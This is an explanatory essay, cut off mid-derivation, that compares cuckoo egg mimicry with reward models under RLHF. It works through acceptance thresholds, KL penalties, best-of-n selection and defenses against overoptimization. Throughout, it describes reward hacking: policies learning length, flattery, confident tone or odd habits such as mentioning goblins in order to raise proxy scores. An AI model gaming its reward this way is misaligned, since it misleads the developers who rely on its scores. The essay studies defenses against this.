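# Host–parasite coevolution as a model for reward models under policy optimization

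## Brood parasites, reward models and how they correspond

A brood parasite leaves its eggs for another animal, the host, to raise. The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) does this to reed warblers and other small birds. A warbler cannot observe whose egg it is sitting on, so it has to judge by the egg's color and markings. Over many generations, the eggs of cuckoos that use warblers have come to look much like warbler eggs.

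Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, face a similar problem. They want good answers, but checking every answer properly would cost too much. So they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The reward model's only input is the text. If people tended to prefer long or flattering answers in its training data, length and flattery raise the score, and the language model learns to produce more of both.

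Biologists have spent decades measuring which defenses work for hosts and what hosts lose by using them. How far these findings apply to reward models depends on how closely the parts of the two systems correspond.

### One parasitized nest

Reed warblers (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*) nest along the waterways at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire. Each pair holds 11 to 35 meters of reed fringe and usually lays four eggs. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports on this population, which Davies and his colleagues have followed since 1985. A nest is most vulnerable during the three days starting with the first egg, when a female cuckoo may remove one of the warbler's eggs and lay one of her own. Cuckoos parasitized 24% of the nests in 1985.

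The female cuckoo lays her eggs in secret because hosts attack cuckoos near the nest and may inspect their clutch more closely after seeing one. Great reed warblers can even kill cuckoos, according to *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*.

If the cuckoo gets away unseen, the warbler returns to a clutch with one foreign egg in it. It can incubate the whole clutch, throw out the foreign egg, or abandon the nest and build another. Biologists count both ejection and desertion as rejection. A host whose bill is too small to grasp the egg has to pierce the shell before ejecting it, and *Common cuckoo eggs are more resistant to puncture by the host* sets out the hypothesis that parasites evolved thick shells partly to resist this.

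A warbler that keeps the cuckoo's egg loses its own brood, because the cuckoo hatchling, still blind and naked, pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed only the cuckoo chick, and the cuckoo that laid the egg does none of the incubation or rearing. *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009) showed by experiment that the effort of eviction sets back the chick's own growth, though the chick later catches up.

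Rejecting an egg can also harm the host. Thorogood and Davies measured this with painted resin eggs, which they or their colleagues slipped into nests during laying. In 1985 and 1986, the warblers lost at least one egg of their own in 8 of 17 ejections. A bird cannot pierce resin, so the figure for real cuckoo eggs may differ. A bird that deserts its nest has to build a new one. And since about three nests in four held no cuckoo egg in 1985, a warbler that threw out any slightly unusual egg would often have thrown out its own. A host can therefore make two kinds of error. An acceptance error is keeping an egg it should refuse, and a rejection error is refusing an egg it should keep. Both lower the host's fitness, which is roughly the number of its own offspring that survive to breed.

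The usual account is that the host compares each egg with a template, a stored standard of what its own egg looks like, and rejects the egg when the mismatch exceeds some threshold. The template may be inborn or learned. The 1985–1986 tests fit this account well. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 resin eggs that copied those of cuckoos specializing in other hosts, which were either plain pale blue or pale gray with brown speckles. They rejected 1 of 25 that copied the green, heavily spotted egg of the cuckoos that use reed warblers. When the birds had first found a model adult cuckoo at the nest, however, they rejected 9 of 23 of the same green eggs. Appearance therefore decides most cases, but what the bird has recently seen can change the threshold.

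A second population showed much the same split. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports that reed warblers rejected 3.6% of 28 eggs from other reed warbler nests and 61.8% of 204 eggs painted plain brown or blue.

A female cuckoo whose eggs match the host's poorly loses more of them and leaves fewer daughters, so over generations the lineage's eggs shift toward whatever the hosts accept. The lineage adapts without any individual cuckoo designing its egg or needing to know what warblers look for.

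### One round of preference training

The procedure on the machine side is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of several training stages in current practice. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF is used to instill style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning handles tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF starts from a language model that already answers questions. Researchers call this model the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into answers.

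At the start of the round, developers collect two candidate answers to a prompt $x$, and an annotator marks the better one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that developers often break longer rankings into such pairs as well.

Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

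$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the other one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the two answers score the same, the model gives each an even chance and the loss is 0.69. A lead of two points for the preferred answer means a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. If the preferred answer trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong.

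Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so no particular score means "good enough". The loss also depends only on how well the scores predict the choice, so a feature that merely accompanies good answers in the data works as well as one that makes them good.

The third step is policy optimization. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. Left alone, this can push the policy a long way from the model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for drift. The full objective is

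$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

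$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference have identical distributions. If the reference assigns 50% probability to each of two answers and the policy has moved to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. It grows quickly when the policy favors answers that the reference would almost never give. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular safeguard of its kind, in use in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

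The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because it shows what the pressure on the policy amounts to:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores a single point higher, the best policy with $\beta = 1$ gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in its favor are about 22,000 to 1. These odds are the same regardless of why the answer scored higher.

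Developers can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy produces $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert distinguishes this from rejection sampling, in which developers then train the policy on the selected answers. Since KL divergence can be measured for best-of-$n$ too, experimenters can compare the pressure from selection and from training on the same scale.

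Reward models sometimes give high scores to silly answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI explained in April 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and the model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to otherwise similar answers. The models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and their answers went into the training data of new models, which picked up the habit too.

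*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists more common features of this type, including length, agreement with the user, an authoritative tone and heavy formatting. It writes $r^\star$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy used in training, and uses "reward hacking" to mean that optimization moves the policy toward answers that raise $\tilde r$ while lowering $r^\star$. If the score keeps rising as true quality falls, the policy is overoptimized. Developers may then collect judgments on the policy's newest answers, retrain the reward model and start another round.

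### Proxy failure

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) presents the nearest published framework that covers both biology and machine learning. It opens with Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government paid for dead rats and later, for convenience, for rat tails. Thousands of tails came in, but people soon noticed more and more live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty.

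The framework has four terms. A regulator is any entity with an apparent goal, and the goal is the state of affairs it seeks to establish. Agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects. A proxy is the output or property of an agent that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. In Hanoi, the government was the regulator, fewer rats was the goal, the rat catchers were the agents and the tails were the proxy. Neither regulators nor agents need a mind. A peahen choosing a mate counts as a regulator, and agents can be passive as long as they vary and the feedback selects among them.

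John and colleagues argue that a pressure toward failure arises when the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, and when there are many ways to influence the proxy that partly bypass the goal. For example, a language model that checks a date without saying so improves its answer but not how the answer looks. A clearer explanation improves both, while a confident tone improves only how the answer looks. Feedback based on how answers look shifts the policy toward a confident tone, possibly at the expense of checking dates.

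Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail, though. Some proxies hold up because they have a tight causal link to the goal, and others inflate but stay informative. The constraint that John and colleagues stress most is selection on the regulator itself. A firm that rewards its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt, and an animal that falls for deceptive signals leaves fewer descendants.

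They call it a proxy treadmill when an agent and a regulator keep responding to each other's moves. Their main example is pregnancy in primates and horses. Mothers once used a hormone as a sign of a viable embryo, and embryos evolved a mimic of that hormone. Several rounds later, embryos produce enormous quantities of the mimic, and mothers require that much.

This is fairly loose as a theory. John and colleagues concede that they do not know what a formal model of the common mechanism would look like, and that no one has rigorously tested their claim that complexity makes failure more likely. They supply a set of roles and a reason to expect trouble, but no way to determine how strict a host or a reward model should be.

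### The correspondence

With those roles in hand, the nest and the training run line up as follows.

| Role in proxy failure | In the nest | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Means by which the regulator judges | Host recognition system (template and threshold) | Reward model |
| Inputs to the proxy | Egg traits, such as color and spotting | Answer features, such as length and tone |
| Agent | Parasite lineage | Policy under training |
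| Goal | Host fitness | True quality, meaning what the designers want |
| Revision of the regulator | Host evolution or learning | Reward-model retraining |

Strictly speaking, the proxy is the single quantity that the traits add up to, which is closeness to the template for an egg and the reward score for an answer. The host then accepts or rejects each egg, whereas a Bradley–Terry reward model only ranks answers against each other, so training has no rejection threshold unless someone adds one.

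The agent row is the loosest match of the five, because a cuckoo lineage gains only at the host's expense, while the same policy produces both good and bad answers. The two entries in the goal row differ in how directly they can be measured. A field biologist can count fledglings, but experimenters can only approximate true quality, using a program that verifies answers, human judgment or a stronger reward model that they don't use in training.

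The last row matters most for anyone who wants to adapt birds' defenses for reward models. Warblers that raise cuckoos leave fewer young of their own, so selection acts on the host's recognition system without anyone having to notice the problem. A reward model suffers no comparable loss when it gives a bad answer a high score, so developers have to notice the error and pay for new judgments to correct it.

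Much of this is established in one field or the other. The arms race between cuckoos and their hosts is a standard case of coevolution. Wang and colleagues call the machine version "evaluator–policy co-adaptation", in which the two sides often settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them. John and colleagues have also published a general comparison between biology and machine learning, but their table of examples, which ranges from monetary policy to embryo selection, doesn't include brood parasites. Its AI entries list objective functions, clicks and time on a platform, and a search algorithm as proxies, but not reward models that learn from preferences. The closest example to a cuckoo in their article is a weed that evolved to resemble a crop and so escapes the farmer. They also distinguish the proxy treadmill from host–parasite arms races in general, because the treadmill always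 involves a signal and its interpretation, while other arms races need not. Egg mimicry does involve a signal that the host interprets, so it arguably counts as a proxy treadmill, but this is an inference from their definition and not a claim they make. The comparison in the table above is also an inference. It combines parts of two separate literatures, the row-by-row match is new here but may have precedents, and each row needs its own evidence.

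## Theory with a fixed opponent: where to set the rejection threshold

This section assumes that parasites never change, so cuckoos keep laying the same eggs whatever their hosts do. There is then a best threshold for how different an egg must look from a warbler's own before the warbler throws it out. Biologists worked out how to calculate this threshold decades ago. With some adjustments, the same calculation applies to a developer deciding how far to trust a reward model's scores.

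### Reeve's acceptance threshold

The standard theory, published by the biologist Kern Reeve in 1989, deals with recognition within a species, as when a guard at an insect nest has to let nest-mates in and keep strangers out. His threshold, too, is a limit on mismatch with a template. Nest-mates differ among themselves and some strangers resemble them, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, rejecting nest-mates or admitting strangers, only by increasing the other. The best threshold gives the highest average fitness. The threshold can shift with circumstances, such as how often the animal meets strangers (Suarez, Scharf and colleagues, 2020, *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems*).

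*The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) extended the approach to recognition between species, as between cuckoos and their hosts. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) applies it to eggs, with two overlapping curves, one for the mismatch of the host's own eggs and one for the mismatch of foreign eggs. The further apart the peaks, the easier a foreign egg is to detect.

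The rule itself takes only a few lines. Let $p$ be the chance that an egg is foreign, $C_a$ the cost of an acceptance error and $C_r$ the cost of a rejection error. Write $f_{\text{own}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{foreign}}(x)$ for how often own and foreign eggs show a mismatch of $x$. Keeping an egg with mismatch $x$ has an expected cost proportional to $p\,f_{\text{foreign}}(x)\,C_a$, and throwing it out has one proportional to $(1-p)\,f_{\text{own}}(x)\,C_r$. The host should reject when the first is larger, which means when

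$$\frac{f_{\text{foreign}}(x)}{f_{\text{own}}(x)} > B, \qquad B = \frac{(1-p)\,C_r}{p\,C_a}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more often a foreign egg looks like this than one of the host's own does. The host should reject the egg when this ratio exceeds $B$, which is higher when foreign eggs are rarer and when throwing out one of its own eggs does more harm.

To get numbers, let both curves be normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for own eggs and on $d$ for foreign ones. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then $dx - d^2/2$, and the host should reject when

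$$x > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln B}{d}$$

Let $C_a = 1$, for the loss of a whole brood, and $C_r = 0.25$, for the loss of one egg out of four. A parasitized clutch of four contains one cuckoo egg, so $p = 0.05$ corresponds to cuckoos parasitizing 20% of nests, and $p = 0.2$ to 80%.

| Chance that an egg is foreign ($p$) | Separation ($d$) | Best threshold | Own eggs rejected | Foreign eggs accepted |
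|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 1.78 | 3.8% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.37 | 0.04% | 99.8% |

No threshold does better than the one in the last row, even though a host using it appears to have no defense. Its average loss is 0.050 per egg, practically the same as accepting everything. A threshold halfway between the two peaks would catch 60% of the foreign eggs, but the host would also throw out 40% of its own, and the average loss would rise to 0.115. A host that keeps a cuckoo egg may therefore be behaving optimally, and may even have recognized the egg.

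The calculation is simplified by treating each egg separately. For instance, if a cuckoo egg stays in the nest, the host's own eggs are doomed anyway, so throwing one of them out does no further harm.

### Reed warblers and cuckoo eggs

Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik applied this reasoning to reed warblers in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism determine whether reed warblers should accept* (1996). They used the birds' responses to model eggs to estimate the costs and benefits of rejection in parasitized and unparasitized nests. They found that reed warblers should accept a well-matched cuckoo egg if cuckoos parasitize fewer than 19–41% of nests, and reject it above that threshold. The average parasitism rate in Britain was 6%, and the warblers did tend to accept such eggs. They usually switched to rejection when they had seen a cuckoo at the nest.

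In the formula, the sight of a cuckoo raises $p$. To raise it from 6% to somewhere between 19% and 41%, a sighting must be about 4 to 11 times as likely at a nest that gets a cuckoo egg as at one that doesn't. Real sightings may not be that informative. In *Egg mimicry, not the sight of a common cuckoo, is the cue*, Štětková, Šulc and colleagues filmed 70 parasitized nests of great reed warblers, a larger relative, in the Czech Republic. The birds rejected the cuckoo egg in 20 of the 49 nests where they had seen a cuckoo laying and in 6 of the 21 where they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Background color did predict rejection. Štětková and colleagues suggest that cuckoos often visit a nest without laying in it, which makes a sighting a poor clue.

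Another possible reason is that cuckoos parasitized 76.5% of nests at that site, so $p$ was already high before any sighting and had less room to rise. But a high $p$ should also make the birds strict, and the theory explains less well why they kept 44 of the 70 cuckoo eggs.

At the other extreme, even rare mistakes can make rejection a bad policy. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, compared a warbler that accepts everything with one that tries to discriminate. Let $q$ be the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, $s$ the clutch size, $h$ the chance that the discriminating bird catches the cuckoo egg, and $b$ the number of its own eggs it breaks in the process. Let $e$ be the chance that it throws out one of its own eggs when there is no cuckoo egg. The two strategies pay equally when

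$$e = \frac{q\,h\,(s - 1 - b)}{1 - q}$$

With 4 eggs, and with $h = 0.19$ and $b = 0.3$ from earlier work at Wicken Fen, the break-even error rate at 1% parasitism is 0.0052. A bird that makes this mistake in more than about one in 200 unparasitized nests would do better to accept every egg. At the British average of 6% parasitism, the break-even rate is roughly one in 30.

Lindholm also put the same type of model egg into nests at four sites in England and Wales, where parasitism ranged from zero to 9%. The birds rejected more eggs where parasitism was higher. Genetic differences between the populations probably don't explain this, because young reed warblers settle nearly 50 kilometers from their birthplace on average, which mixes the populations. More likely, individual birds adjust to local risk. Placing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest made no difference at the two sites where she tried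 it, neither of which had any parasitism at the time. If $p$ starts near zero, even a tenfold increase leaves it small, so this result is roughly what we would expect. However, Lindholm notes that the birds may not have taken the stuffed cuckoo for a real one.

*How to detect a cuckoo egg* (Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem, 1999) develops a fuller model in three stages. In the first, the host knows exactly what its eggs look like. The second adds perceptual errors, and in the third the host has to learn its eggs' appearance by imprinting. The model's least obvious prediction is that hosts should throw out their own eggs mainly when mimicry is intermediate. The simple example above has the same property. At $p = 0.05$, the best threshold rejects 0.04% of the host's own eggs when $d = 0.5$, a maximum of 3.9% when $d$ is about 1.8, and 0.8% when $d = 4$. Rejecting eggs by appearance isn't worthwhile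 when mimicry is nearly perfect, and when mimicry is crude the host can do it with little risk to its own eggs.

### How the predictions have fared

Thirty years after Reeve's paper, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, went through the 361 papers that cited it. Only 45 had drawn a hypothesis directly from one of his models. Of these, 79.5% found what the theory predicted, 11.4% found it in part and 9.1% found something else. (These percentages fit 35, 5 and 4 papers out of 44, so one paper seems to have dropped out of the count.)

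That is a decent record, but Reeve is a co-author of the review, which is a tally rather than a formal meta-analysis. Over three-quarters of the 45 papers also concern just one of his six models, in which a guard's chance of meeting strangers is fixed. Across all the data-driven papers, insects made up more than half of the study species and birds 18%.

In several studies that did not match the theory, the animals changed their threshold but the errors did not trade off as predicted. Grey shrike-thrushes became more discriminating about lyrebird imitations of their song after hearing other lyrebird songs, but their rejection errors did not shift as expected. In other studies, the measurements probably missed subtler behavior. Two species of ant, for example, did not attack strangers from other nests but did treat them differently. The hardest case for the theory is a paper wasp whose colonies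 are parasitized by a related species. These wasps meet more strangers and so should be stricter, but they made more errors of both kinds. No threshold setting would explain this, and Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may manipulate the wasps' recognition system.

Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, put painted eggs into the nests of American robins and European blackbirds. The robins rejected about 78% of eggs browner than their own but less than 1% of bluer eggs. Blackbirds showed a weaker bias in the same direction. These results contradict a rejection threshold based on the total difference in color between an egg and the bird's own, which most studies had assumed birds respond to. They don't necessarily contradict the likelihood-ratio rule. The cowbirds that parasitize robins lay browner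 eggs than robins do, so a blue egg can be very different from a robin's own and still be poor evidence of parasitism.

The trade-off between accepting foreign eggs and rejecting the host's own also depends on the shape of the curves. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the zitting cisticola, an African warbler whose eggs fall into six distinct types, such as blue with dark speckles or white with pale blotches. In 90 nests, the researchers swapped one egg for another cisticola's. The birds rejected 51 of 52 eggs of a different type, accepted 35 of 38 of the same type and threw out one of their own eggs in one nest. After correcting for which eggs were available, the researchers estimated that cisticolas would accept 15% of foreign eggs, against more than 35% for three related hosts, two of which have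 eggs that vary continuously. With $n$ equally common types, a random foreign egg matches the host's type one time in $n$, and a host that rejects by type never loses an egg of its own. Four species are too few to establish that distinct types cause the difference, but the paper's simulations show that the mechanism works.

### Filtering single answers

The idea translates most directly to language models as a filter. The developer sets a cutoff, and the system withholds any answer that scores below it, then tries again, declines to answer or passes the question to a person. A low score corresponds to a large mismatch, $p$ is the share of bad answers, $C_a$ is the harm from a bad answer that gets through, and $C_r$ is the loss from withholding a good one.

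Rejecting a good answer can do far less harm than rejecting a warbler's own egg, because a language model can easily produce another answer, whereas a warbler cannot so easily replace an egg. With $p = 0.05$ and $d = 2$ as before, but $C_r = 0.01$, the best threshold drops from 1.78 to 0.17. The filter then discards 43% of good answers and lets through only 3% of bad ones. Losing that share of its own eggs would be ruinous for a warbler, but the threshold is sensible for a developer who can generate the extra answers.

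Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and mediocre for another. To set a cutoff, developers need a sample of answers whose quality they already know to estimate the two curves from.

If the scores carry no information, the best rule ignores them, just as a host does best to ignore a mismatch that barely separates its own eggs from foreign ones. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, found this in a test with multiple-choice science questions. They paired a model that reads text and images with an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled, and used 200 questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give the reward. Once the reward model's accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best weight was zero, or negative if they allowed it. A reliably wrong reward model is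 still useful because one can do the opposite of what it recommends. They also show that, for questions with two possible answers, if the models' scores follow a joint normal distribution, choosing the answer with the higher optimally weighted score amounts to a likelihood-ratio test, which is also the host's rule.

### Limiting how hard to optimize

During policy optimization, the developer decides how strongly to push the policy toward high scores, rather than whether to accept or reject single answers. The question for the theory is then when pushing harder does more harm than good. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes several ways to limit the push.

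One option is to bound the reward. In the simplest version, any score above some cap counts as the cap. In the exact solution for the policy from the previous section, two answers that both reach the cap then keep the relative odds they had in the reference model, however far apart their original scores were. The policy therefore gains nothing by raising a score past the cap. But it can still use length or flattery to reach the cap, and a low cap also removes the reward for real improvements.

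Another safeguard is a KL budget, which limits how far the policy may drift from the reference model. How much it protects depends on how likely the reference is to give the answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A policy that always gives one particular answer has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is now the probability of that answer under the reference. This is 0.69 if the reference gives the answer half the time, and 6.9 if it gives it one time in a thousand. A budget of 1 would rule out complete convergence on the rare answer but not on the common one.

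*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) examines both situations in a model with few enough possible outputs to compute every quantity exactly. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 as optimization strengthened, then fell to 0.40. An optimizer that could adjust only one parameter, within a limit, avoided most of this damage and ended at 0.60. But the same kind of restriction helped little when the proxy overrated an output that was already common. True reward fell to 0.04, while the proxy stood at 0.87.

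Early stopping means watching an indicator during training and halting before quality collapses. The proxy score isn't enough on its own, because it keeps rising during overoptimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checks from outside the loop, including human judgments held back from training.

The most fully developed method of this kind is for best-of-$n$ selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the answer that the reward model scores highest out of $n$ is more likely than the others to be overrated, and more so as $n$ grows.

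To make this precise, they replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's answers. A single random answer is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ has the density

$$n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

which piles up near 1 as $n$ grows. One random answer has a 5% chance of coming from the top 5% of scores. The best of 10 has a 40% chance, and the best of 50 a 92% chance.

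Suppose that true reward equals $u$ up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it, because the very highest scores go to answers that exploit the reward model. The expected true reward is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^{\,n+1}$$

It rises from 0.45 at $n = 1$ to 0.62 at $n = 4$, then falls to 0.07 at $n = 50$, while the proxy score rises throughout. A developer who knew this curve would stop at $n = 4$.

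HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for this stopping point. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, for which a more expensive judge can stand in, and the algorithm solves for the $n$ at which the slope of expected true reward is zero:

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. A variant called soft best-of-$n$ keeps $n$ fixed and picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. The setting to tune is then $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the choice favors higher scores. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$.

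The method relies on a theorem that expected true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose true reward is 1 in the bottom half of the percentiles and between 0.9 and 0.999, and zero elsewhere. Its expected value is 0.60 at $n = 1$, 0.39 at $n = 3$, 0.95 at $n = 50$ and 0.01 at $n = 5{,}000$, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds when true reward rises with the percentile up to some point and falls after it, which is the usual picture of overoptimization. With a less regular reward model, a developer should plot the whole curve before trusting a single solution.

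In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy disagree with the true reward only at the top of the range. Even when the disagreement covered just the top 5%, soft best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ from around $n = 50$ onward. They then trained small reward models on up to 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used an established reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Tuning found the peak in true reward and avoided the later decline in the runs where overoptimization appeared. If the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best choice was to leave the reference model's answers alone. The models were small by current standards, and the "true" reward was itself a learned model, so the size of the gains may not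 carry over, though the logic should.

### Moving distributions

All these calculations take the two curves as given. That is reasonable for best-of-$n$, because the policy stays the same and the formula $n\,u^{n-1}$ describes exactly how selection shifts the answers. One calibration is enough until the model or the prompts change.

Training is different because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the policy draws its answers from its own current distribution, and each update changes that distribution. A cutoff or stopping point that a developer calibrated on earlier answers may fit later ones badly. Training makes bad answers that score well more common, and these were rare in the calibration sample. Wang and colleagues describe the same process as small imperfections in a proxy growing into systematic exploitation once the policy leaves the range in which the proxy is reliable.

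Cuckoos do something similar over generations, and the egg example shows how much it matters. When $d = 2$, the host with $p = 0.05$ and a threshold of 1.78 accepts 41% of foreign eggs. If mimicry improves until $d = 1$ and the host keeps the same threshold, it accepts 78%, and its average loss per egg rises from 0.030 to 0.048. If the host recalculates, its best threshold is 2.06, which is more permissive. It then accepts about 85% of foreign eggs, and its average loss is 0.047, barely lower than with the old threshold. Nearly all the increase comes from the greater overlap between the curves, which only a better cue or a more distinctive egg would reduce.

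## Theory and simulation with an opponent that adapts

The examples so far let a host reset its threshold but simply assumed any changes in the cuckoo's eggs. When both sides adapt, the best choice for each depends on what the other does. Biologists have studied this with game theory and with simulations in which both sides evolve.

### A three-way tug-of-war

*Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure* (Sheehan and Reeve, 2020) models recognition as a tug-of-war among three players. The discriminator chooses whom to feed or admit, the target is the individual it should choose, and the mimic gains if the discriminator chooses wrongly. In a parasitized nest, these are the host parent, its own young and the cuckoo. All three can invest resources in influencing the outcome. A discriminator might evolve sharper vision, a target a more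 distinctive appearance, and a mimic a closer resemblance to the target.

Let $e_d$, $e_t$ and $e_m$ be the efforts of the discriminator, target and mimic. Accuracy $A$ is the probability that the discriminator chooses the target over the mimic:

$$A = \frac{a + e_t + e_d}{a + e_t + e_d + e_m}$$

Here $a$ is a small positive constant, so a mimic that makes no effort never succeeds. Each player has a stake $\Delta$, which is how much it gains from its preferred outcome, and an encounter rate $u$, which is how often it finds itself in a situation with all three players present. The payoffs are

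$$w_d = u_d\,\Delta_d\,A - e_d^2, \qquad w_t = u_t\,\Delta_t\,A - e_t, \qquad w_m = u_m\,\Delta_m\,(1-A) - e_m$$

The discriminator's cost rises with the square of its effort, while the other two pay a constant price per unit. At equilibrium, another unit of effort would cost each player exactly what it gains. Write $S = a + e_t + e_d$ for the total effort that favors recognition, and $T = S + e_m$ for the effort of all three. The three first-order conditions are then

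$$\frac{u_d\Delta_d\,e_m}{T^2} = 2e_d, \qquad \frac{u_t\Delta_t\,e_m}{T^2} = 1, \qquad \frac{u_m\Delta_m\,S}{T^2} = 1$$

The target's and mimic's conditions together imply that $S/e_m = u_t\Delta_t / (u_m\Delta_m)$. With $k = \Delta_m/\Delta_t$ for the ratio of their stakes and $j = u_m/u_t$ for the ratio of their encounter rates, accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + jk}$$

A cuckoo egg almost always shares a nest with host eggs. If cuckoos parasitize a quarter of the nests, a host egg shares its nest with a cuckoo egg only a quarter of the time, so $j = 4$. If the cuckoo also has twice as much at stake as the host's young, $k = 2$ and accuracy is 1/9, or 11%.

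Sheehan and Reeve use this result to explain several puzzles. Honeybee workers do not seem to favor full sisters over half-sisters. If a queen mates equally with 20 males, only 5% of the workers that tend a larva are its full sisters, so most larvae would gain far more by hiding their parentage than by advertising it. But in colonies of gulls or penguins, parents recognize their young accurately. A chick that begs from the wrong adult and is refused loses little, because it can go home to its own parents.

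The formula also gives a plausible figure for the Czech great reed warblers from the previous section. With 76.5% of nests parasitized, $j$ is about 1.3, and equal stakes would give an accuracy of 43%, compared with the 37% of cuckoo eggs that the birds rejected. This is weak support because $k$ was not measured, and one could fit almost any rejection rate by choosing its value. An accuracy below 50% is also odd for a choice between two candidates, since a discriminator could do better by choosing at random. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of effects than exact percentages.

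### Why the discriminator's effort cancels out

The formula for accuracy includes neither the discriminator's stake nor its effort, because the target keeps adding effort until the gain from another unit no longer exceeds the fixed penalty for adding it. That point depends on the total $S$, whoever supplies it. If the discriminator adds effort, the target reduces its own by the same amount.

This stops working once the target's effort has fallen to zero. Sheehan and Reeve leave that case unsolved because of its complexity, but it matters for reward models. A good answer doesn't become easier to recognize when the reward model keeps missing it. The policy puts effort into whatever raises the score, which helps exploitative answers as much as good ones. No player fills the target's role unless designers make good answers checkable.

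The case turns out to be manageable if $a$ is negligible and all the encounter rates are 1. The solution and the numbers below are calculated here from Sheehan and Reeve's equations and do not appear in their paper. With $S = e_d$, the mimic's condition gives $T = \Delta_m A$, so the discriminator's effort is $\Delta_m A^2$. Putting this into the discriminator's own condition leaves one equation:

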